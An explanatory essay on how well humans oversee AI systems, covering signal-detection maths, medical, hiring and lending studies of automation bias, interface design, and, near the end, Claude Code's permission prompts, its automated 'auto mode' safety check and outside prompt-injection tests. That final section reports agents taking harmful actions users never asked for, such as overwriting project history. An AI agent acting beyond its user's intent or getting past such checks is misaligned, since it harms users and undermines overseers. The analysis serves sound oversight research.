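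In aviation, tracing can lead to a designer instead of the operator. Modern airliners have systems that steer them away from an imminent collision. Pilots can override these systems, but the default policy is to defer to them in a split-second emergency. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think pilots should check beforehand whether the equipment will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check and later cannot prevent a collision may be responsible for it in the same way as a drunk driver.

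Pilots can't inspect everything themselves, so they rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If a pilot did nothing wrong and the system still made a collision impossible to avoid, responsibility may lie with the system's designers. Designers therefore have a duty to make sure users can check a system without undue difficulty. Pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, could hardly check how MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, would behave when their training materials did not adequately describe it.

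The four conditions describe an individual overseer at a particular time, whereas meaningful human control describes a whole arrangement of people and machines. An elevator with no operator can be under meaningful human control if an engineer understands it and accepts responsibility for how it behaves. When a stop button fails, Sterz and colleagues' conditions explain why the worker could not help, and tracing points to whoever should have tested the cable. The accounts are compatible because Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same risk. Relatedly, the EDPS warns against adding a human in order to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

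### Oversight as signal detection

Neither account provides a way to measure how good an overseer is. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions based on unclear evidence, such as whether a faint blip on a radar screen is an aircraft. In oversight, the "signal" is an AI error. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and rejecting a correct output is a false alarm.

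The theory separates sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Response bias is how readily the overseer reports an error, given the same evidence. Of two equally sensitive reviewers, one may report an error at the slightest doubt and the other only when certain.

Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors as well as inaccurate ones, so somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count the errors. A decision can also be only partly wrong, as when an insurer pays for ten days in a nursing home but the patient needed twelve. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, pointed out that real events often don't fit into two categories, and proposed a version of the theory in which something can be a signal to some degree. The calculations below use the simpler version,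 in which each output is either right or wrong.

### When does review reduce errors?

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the overseer catches, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides. Assume that every answer is a yes or a no, so that overriding a wrong answer corrects it and overriding a correct answer makes it wrong. On average, review removes *e·h* errors per case and adds (1 − *e*)·*f* new ones. It lowers the total only if

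*e·h* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

The table shows this for 1,000 cases and an overseer who catches 60 percent of the AI's errors. The 60 percent is an illustration, since measured detection rates depend on the task.

| AI error rate (*e*) | Correct outputs overridden (*f*) | Errors without review | AI errors missed | Errors added by overseer | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 50 | 20 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
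| 5% | 1% | 50 | 20 | 9.5 | 29.5 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 5 | 2 | 49.75 | 51.75 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 5 | 2 | 9.95 | 11.95 |

An overseer can catch most of an AI's mistakes and still make things worse by overriding correct outputs. If the AI gets 50 of every 1,000 outputs wrong, an overseer who wrongly overrides 5 percent of the 950 correct ones adds about 48 errors, which can be more than they remove. If the overseer wrongly overrides only 1 percent, review reduces the total number of errors by about two-fifths.

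If the provider improves the product until only 0.5 percent of its outputs are wrong, the overseer who wrongly overrides 1 percent of correct outputs, and who was a great help before, now more than doubles the number of errors. To help, the overseer would have to keep *f* below about 0.3 percent, or one correct output in every 330. An overseer whose performance stays the same can therefore become harmful as the AI improves.

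The inequality means that review lowers the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the first row of the table, the overseer makes 77.5 overrides, and only 30 are right. A hospital or an insurer could check whether its own overrides meet this condition by having an expert recheck a sample of them, without knowing the AI's overall error rate.

### Better judgement or more caution?

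An overseer can reduce false alarms by becoming more perceptive, or just by demanding stronger evidence before overriding anything. Signal detection theory has a measure for each:

- Sensitivity: *d′* = *Z*(*h*) − *Z*(*f*)
- Threshold: *c* = −½ [*Z*(*h*) + *Z*(*f*)]

Here *Z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher *d′* means better judgement, and a higher *c* means more caution. The overseer in the first row of the table has a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.9. If this person's sensitivity stays the same but they become more cautious until *f* falls to 1 percent, *h* falls from 60 to about 33 percent. The total is then about 43 errors, fewer than both the earlier 67.5 and the 50 without review. Reaching 29.5 errors would require a sensitivity of about 2.6, so the overseer's judgement would have to improve, perhaps through better information or training.

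When the AI's error rate is only 0.5 percent, caution alone achieves very little. At the threshold that minimises total errors, this overseer would catch about 3 percent of the AI's mistakes, so never intervening would be almost as good.

The design of a product can change people's thresholds, meaning how much evidence they need before they decide that something is present. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) describes an experiment in which 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some had no AI assistance, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or sensitivity. But people who saw recommendations accepted weaker evidence that the theme was present than people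 without AI did, while people with only the exploratory tools had roughly the same threshold as those without AI. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was present, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold.

The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, and the threshold was for seeing a theme, not for rejecting the AI's advice. We can't assume radiologists would react the same way. Even so, the result suggests that designers can change which mistakes people make without changing their overall accuracy, so a company that tests only for accuracy could miss the effect.

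Designers also choose how readily the software raises an alarm. They usually aim for the best balance between detections and false alarms by the software alone. *Systems with Human Monitors*, a mathematical analysis of automated alarms, found that this does not give the best results from the person and the software together.

### Unequal costs and limited time

So far the calculation has treated all errors as equally bad. If an uncaught AI error does harm *A* and a wrong override does harm *B*, review is worthwhile only if

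*e·h·A* > (1 − *e*)·*f·B*

Suppose all the brain-bleed software's mistakes are missed bleeds, and all the radiologist's wrong overrides lead to unnecessary scans. With the figures in the first row of the table, review does more good than harm if a missed bleed is at least 1.6 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. If it is ten times as bad, review cuts the total harm from 500 units to 247.5, even though it increases the number of errors.

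The harm a mistaken override could do can also be a reason not to intervene. A pilot who wrongly overrides a collision-avoidance system may cause a crash, so it is sensible to defer to the system in an emergency even if it sometimes gives a false alarm. In radiology, rejecting a correct warning of a bleed is much more dangerous than rejecting a correct all-clear, so a hospital should calculate the risks and benefits of each kind of override separately. These calculations leave out other reasons for having a person there, such as explaining a decision to the patient.

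An overseer also needs time. Reviewing 1,000 cases in eight hours without breaks leaves 28.8 seconds for each. In Benk and Miller's study, participants who were given a recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average to judge 16 words. Those who had to explore the evidence without one took 48.5 seconds, and at that speed 1,000 cases would take about 13.5 hours. A medical file or a job application usually contains far more than 16 words.

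If a proper review takes two minutes, one person can handle 240 cases in a day, so an organisation with 1,000 cases a day would need just over four people. It could instead have one person check a random 240. If the AI gets 5 percent of cases wrong, that person would see about 12 of the 50 errors and catch about seven.

Sterz and colleagues also suggest using software to select the outputs that need review. Suppose it picks 240 of 1,000 cases, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. An overseer who catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly overrides 5 percent of correct outputs would then remove 24 errors and add 10, leaving 36. If the same person reviewed all 1,000 cases, 67.5 errors would remain. The disadvantage of selecting cases is that nobody checks the other 760, so the ten errors among them remain uncorrected.

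## How often do reviewers catch an AI's mistakes?

Researchers usually measure how often reviewers catch an AI's mistakes by planting errors in its advice and counting how many get past a professional. The results vary widely. Inexperienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly only about 20 percent of the time when an AI suggested the wrong rating. Physicians who judged heart sounds did better, at 58 percent. In Sweden, radiologists who screened for breast cancer with an AI found more cancers than radiologists without one, and did much less reading.

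### A heart-sound classifier that broke down

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues published the heart-sound experiment, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, in November 2026. Forty-eight physicians listened to 40 recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations to imitate a failing system. The recommendations were correct for 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

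The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the physicians caught 58 percent of the errors there, not much better than the 50 percent they would get by tossing a coin.

Half of the physicians had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. It didn't help, although the researchers had expected it to, since it makes people examine the evidence for themselves. In the last block, these physicians got 52 percent of their final answers right, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the start, so some of them must have given up a right answer.

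Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. In the group that answered first, physicians lost confidence in their own judgement sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

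The experiment has limits. Eighteen of the participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students, though experience made no difference to the results. Nobody had a patient to examine, and real products rarely go from 90 percent accuracy to zero within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each recording with a picture of a different heart sound, as an extra clue that something was broken. This could have confused participants, but it probably doesn't explain the drop, because their initial answers were based on the same mismatched material and did not get significantly worse.

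It is too early to give up on asking people for their own view before they see the AI's. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before forming a judgement. The heart-sound experiment had only 24 people in each group, so one of the two results may not replicate. Alternatively, the order may matter for some tasks but not others.

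### Doctors with wrong advice

Training doctors to be critical of AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

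Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, they lowered them by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

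Long experience only partly protects reviewers against an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

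| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A mammogram can get one of several ratings, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 58 percent for heart sounds. The AI in the experiment was also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which would make it a poor product, so the experiment measures how radiologists react to a wrong suggestion but not how often they would see one in a clinic.

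People can be bad at catching an AI's errors and still benefit from its advice. In the radiography experiment reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. With those figures, the advice would improve overall accuracy if the AI was right in more than about 26 percent of cases. For students, who lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the threshold would be about 42 percent. A hospital would reasonably accept either tradeoff, unless the AI's mistakes were much more dangerous than the ones it prevented.

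### Recruiters and lenders

In hiring and lending, the mistake that worries regulators most is discrimination, which is hard to see in any single decision. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether professionals would stop it. They work mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and their experiment had three stages:

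1. They asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers against the clock, and to decide how much of a profitable loan to pay back.
2. They trained AI systems to predict who would do well. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left both out.
3. They asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had the generic AI, a third had the fair one and a third had none. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well.

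People with the generic AI were just as likely to follow its advice as people with the fair AI, even though the researchers warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Without any AI, the professionals tended to favour women. They showed no such preference with the fair AI, and they discriminated against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality.

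Gaudeul and colleagues reject automation bias as the explanation. Their participants did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its recommendations. They were more willing to accept advice that suited their own preferences. So a group of overseers can ignore an AI much of the time and still pass on its discrimination, because a small but consistent influence on their decisions shifts the overall result.

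Choosing people to do sums is very different from hiring an accountant, and participants complained that the applicants' profiles left out information they wanted. People may also follow a biased AI more closely when they have less other information. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington experiment in which the qualified candidates had equal credentials and only details such as names signalled their race. Participants' choices mirrored the AI's bias, perhaps because only the recommendation separated the candidates.

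### Automation bias and vigilance

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she reports a brain bleed because the software flagged one, even though the scan looks clear to her. She makes an error of omission if she skims a scan because the software did not flag it and therefore misses a bleed. Experiments with planted advice mostly measure commission. Omission is harder to study because nothing on the screen prompts the person to make a decision.

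Psychologists first described automation bias in pilots. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka argued in the 1990s that people use automated aids as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. This is often sensible, because if a system is right 99 times out of 100, checking everything it does is mostly a waste of effort. But people also rely on the system in the one case it gets wrong, which usually looks like all the others.

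Loss of vigilance is a separate problem, and it affects even people who have no advice to follow. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals by having volunteers watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. An overseer who watches an AI that rarely fails has a similar job, and can lose concentration even if they don't trust the AI.

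Helpful AI assistance can make people worse at noticing the AI's later mistakes. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave users instructions, answers, or both. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, summarised the findings for policymakers. Help designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, was associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. A public agency that measured only speed could therefore record a success while its staff became less vigilant.

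### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation can make the human's job harder. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument applies to any system with a human overseer.

Bainbridge described designers who regard human operators as unreliable and want to replace them. They automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are likely to be difficult. The operator also has to watch for failures, which people do badly when failures are rare, and take over when one happens.

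Taking over requires skill, and people lose skills they do not use. An operator who has mostly watched a computer run a plant has had less practice at adjusting it than one who ran it by hand every day, and has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge added that the problem may stay hidden during the first generation of overseers, because they learned to do the work manually before it was automated. Their successors will not have had that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training people.

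A radiology department could have the same problem if software handled all the straightforward scans and passed on only the ambiguous ones. Senior radiologists might manage well because they have read thousands of ordinary scans. Trainees would have to learn on the hardest cases, without routine scans to show them what normal looks like.

### Do doctors lose their skills?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of experienced doctors at Polish clinics that had introduced such a system. The study compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI help before the system was introduced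 with those they performed without it afterwards. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of about a fifth.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. A later trial in Norway did not find the same effect (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

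| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies tested different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors may get out of the habit of searching carefully while they have AI, and recover once they stop using it. The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a lasting loss, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 percent to roughly 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

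Even a temporary loss matters if it happens while the AI is in use, because that is when the doctor is supposed to notice what the AI misses. Neither study tests Bainbridge's worry about the next generation. Every doctor in the Norwegian trial had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

### Where people and AI do well together

The largest success is in breast-cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial divided almost 106,000 women into two groups, and in one group an AI first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this arrangement detected 29 percent more cancers than standard screening and reduced the radiologists' reading workload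 by 44 percent.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) reports the trial's final results on cancers that screening missed or that appeared before the next round. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference amounts to about 11 women and could easily be due to chance, though Lund University announced it as "fewer missed cancer cases". The trial shows that the AI group was not appreciably worse off, which is impressive given how much less reading the radiologists did. Some of the extra cancers radiologists found with AI may never have caused harm, a problem with any more sensitive screening.

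MASAI tested a whole screening arrangement, in which a radiologist still looked at every mammogram and the AI selected which ones would get a second reader. It did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. England has begun a trial with nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Help from AI can also remove more errors of one kind than it adds. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians classified deposits in neck arteries from written reports. With a language model's help, their most common mistake fell from 88 instances to 21, but 33 of their 800 readings went from right to wrong, mostly in borderline cases. In colonoscopy, the benefit is modest. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence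 on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 routine examinations, in which doctors found adenomas 29.5 percent of the time with AI and 27.3 percent without. With AI, they did not find more of the advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous.

Professionals also sometimes ignore an AI that is right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI identified every severe case of a narrowed heart valve, while cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6 percent. With the AI's help, the cardiologists reported much as before, especially the most experienced.

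Real clinics may also differ from experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of a chatbot used before patients saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot, but the result would be the same if they had paid little attention to it.

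### Better than people, worse than the best

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which predates most of these trials, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

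Averaged over very different experiments, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. A hospital and a sceptic can therefore disagree about the same evidence because they are comparing the combination with different alternatives. It looks good compared with a doctor working without AI, but adding a person often makes decisions less accurate than letting the AI decide.

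The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better on their own. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same screen layout for different tasks. In classifying birds, people were 81 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to trust the AI.

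The heart-sound experiment complicates this picture. Once the classifier began to fail, the physicians did worse with it than they did unaided, although they were better than the AI and the combination should have beaten both. They had read that the AI was 96 percent accurate, and most did not realise that it had become worse than they were. People who are better than an AI may improve on its results and their own by working with it only if they know they are better.

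Other recent results fit the earlier pattern more closely. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. It also cites a later trial that found a modest improvement, and suggests that training or a more collaborative workflow may increase the benefit.

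### What makes the difference

How often reviewers catch an AI's mistakes depends partly on how often it makes them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. The searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. In most experiments on AI advice, researchers have planted errors in a large share of cases, so the results may overestimate how many errors a reviewer would catch when they are rare.

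People also have less reason to check carefully when errors are rare. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 résumés with the help of AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. Employers can pay people to stay alert, but research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that this becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*.

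Reviewers also need evidence that does not come from the AI, and the loan officer with only a credit score had none. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. The AI's own explanation is a poor substitute for independent evidence. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7 percent with a biased AI and to 63.9 percent when the AI also explained its predictions. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. A second opinion may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they saw accuracy cues, including a rating from three other language models.

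Too little time makes mistakes harder to catch. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 485 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle generally made them less accurate, and they still relied heavily on the assistant. But more time doesn't guarantee better checking. The planted errors misled many of the physicians in Pakistan even with an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case.

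Feedback might help people learn when to trust an AI, but researchers have rarely provided it. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. A typical experiment gave people about 30 cases in one session, without practice, so they had little chance to discover where the AI was weak.

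In experiments where the AI explained its answers, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30 when the people received feedback, and underperformed it by 0.31 when they didn't. The 0.30 gain is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Berger and colleagues therefore treat the link as promising, but not as proof that feedback works.

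It would be hard to give many overseers any feedback. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' follow-up interviews complained that they did not know how well they or the AI had done. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. Screening programmes can tell radiologists about cancers they missed, although this may take two years. Recruiters never find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so they may not learn when to overrule a hiring tool even after using it for years.

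## Which design choices help or defeat the overseer?

Reviewers can't get better evidence or more feedback than the product provides. Before anyone starts overseeing the product, its designers decide what the screen shows, what happens if the overseer does nothing, and how often the product stops to ask for approval. They also decide whether mistakes can be undone and how hard it is to say no.

### Twelve graders and an accept button

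The layout of a page can change what overseers think their job is. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops with 12 people with experience grading in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 student answers. That left about 15 seconds per answer, too little to regrade everything. Most of them tried to anyway, and later called the approach inefficient. One explained that "because of the formatting of the answers, I reverted to old habits".

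In a second session, the groups designed their own interfaces on paper. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and kept a single button to finish the task, because a button next to every answer encourages people to judge every answer. All four groups wanted to sort the tests so they could start where checking mattered most, for example with answers given zero or full marks. All four also drew progress bars, though one group later removed its bar. A bar that counts tests reviewed would push people back towards grading them all.

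What participants chose to look for affected how they felt about overruling the AI. One looked for points that students didn't deserve and felt guilty about taking them away. Another, who had the same software and authority, looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed and found overruling it less unpleasant.

Faas and colleagues turned these findings into 12 considerations for designers, drawing on psychological research about what makes work satisfying. They did not test whether any of the paper designs helped people catch more errors. Some of the requests could also backfire. For example, one group wanted the AI to appear as a dancing penguin, but the researchers warn that giving an AI a human-like or animal-like character may make overseers less critical of it.

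Leaving out the accept button makes sense for exam marks, which a university can correct before publishing them. It is riskier for an AI agent that can delete a database while its user isn't watching.

### Claude Code's permission prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these permission prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the figure was 97 percent. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented for whole tasks.

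Many users had also found ways to avoid the questions. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all the checks. Without an automated check, these users would often have had none.

People who approve 97 percent of an agent's commands may still be reviewing them carefully, because most of the commands are harmless. If one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them. Finding out whether people would notice a dangerous command required planting one.

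Anthropic tested whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command from a coding agent. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands actually ran. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions.

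Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

Using both auto mode and the testers would have been hardly better than using auto mode alone, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent.

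Testers also got worse at blocking dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17 percent of those that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while auto mode's detection rate stayed flat.

On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

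### Is the problem the people or the prompt?

Anthropic designed both designs it compared, and it benefits commercially if its agent can work longer without interruption. It says business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. The company published enough figures for readers to check its arithmetic, but its post does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how easy they were to recognise.

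The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the wrong folder. A programmer with a live customer database might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This supports the tester study, but an AI model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own modes and may have used them for different kinds of work.

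Another of Anthropic's tests provides only limited evidence about auto mode's effectiveness. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in material it would read. None of its attacks succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode, but an average of only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks bypassed, so auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent.

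Fatigue can't fully explain the testers' results, because even early in a session they missed about five out of six dangerous commands. Asking them less often would therefore help only a little if the prompt stayed the same.

Signal detection theory suggests that telling people to be more careful would not help much either. Anthropic did not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected about 3 percent, as ordinary users do, their ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones (their sensitivity, or *d′*) was only about 0.8. People with that sensitivity could catch 65 percent of dangerous commands by being quicker to reject commands, but they would also reject about 35 percent of harmless ones. Few people would use a programming tool that way for long. To catch more dangerous commands without rejecting more harmless ones, they would need to understand the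 commands better.

A different prompt might give them that understanding. After another firm, Apollo Research, found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic gave the automated check more context, such as whether a code repository was public and the state of the files. The check's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic's study did not test whether people would also improve if the prompt included similar context, for example that a command would permanently erase two days of unsaved work.

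Users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, so they are willing to say no to it. A plan arrives before the work starts, describes the task in ordinary language and is easy to change, whereas a command arrives in the middle of a task, when approving it is the quickest way to continue. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers also treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, although the agent may later depart from it.

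The study is good evidence that the old default protected people poorly and that auto mode was a better default for most users. But it tested only one way of asking people to oversee AI agents, so it is weak evidence that people can't oversee them.

### Who oversees Claude Code now?

In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without an automated check. Project edits are exempt because the user can review them later with version control. The check covers most riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't influence the result.

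The check has two stages, and Anthropic published results for an early version. The first stage, a fast filter, by itself blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of the dangerous ones in a set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far. The second stage rechecks whatever the filter flags. Adding it cut the wrong blocks to 0.4 percent but raised the misses to 17 percent. Anthropic therefore accepted more missed dangerous actions in return for fewer interruptions, a tradeoff individual users used to make when they decided how carefully to read a prompt.

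In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows what the request meant. A prompt asking about this would rely on people's knowledge of their own intentions, which is probably better than their ability to spot a dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones.

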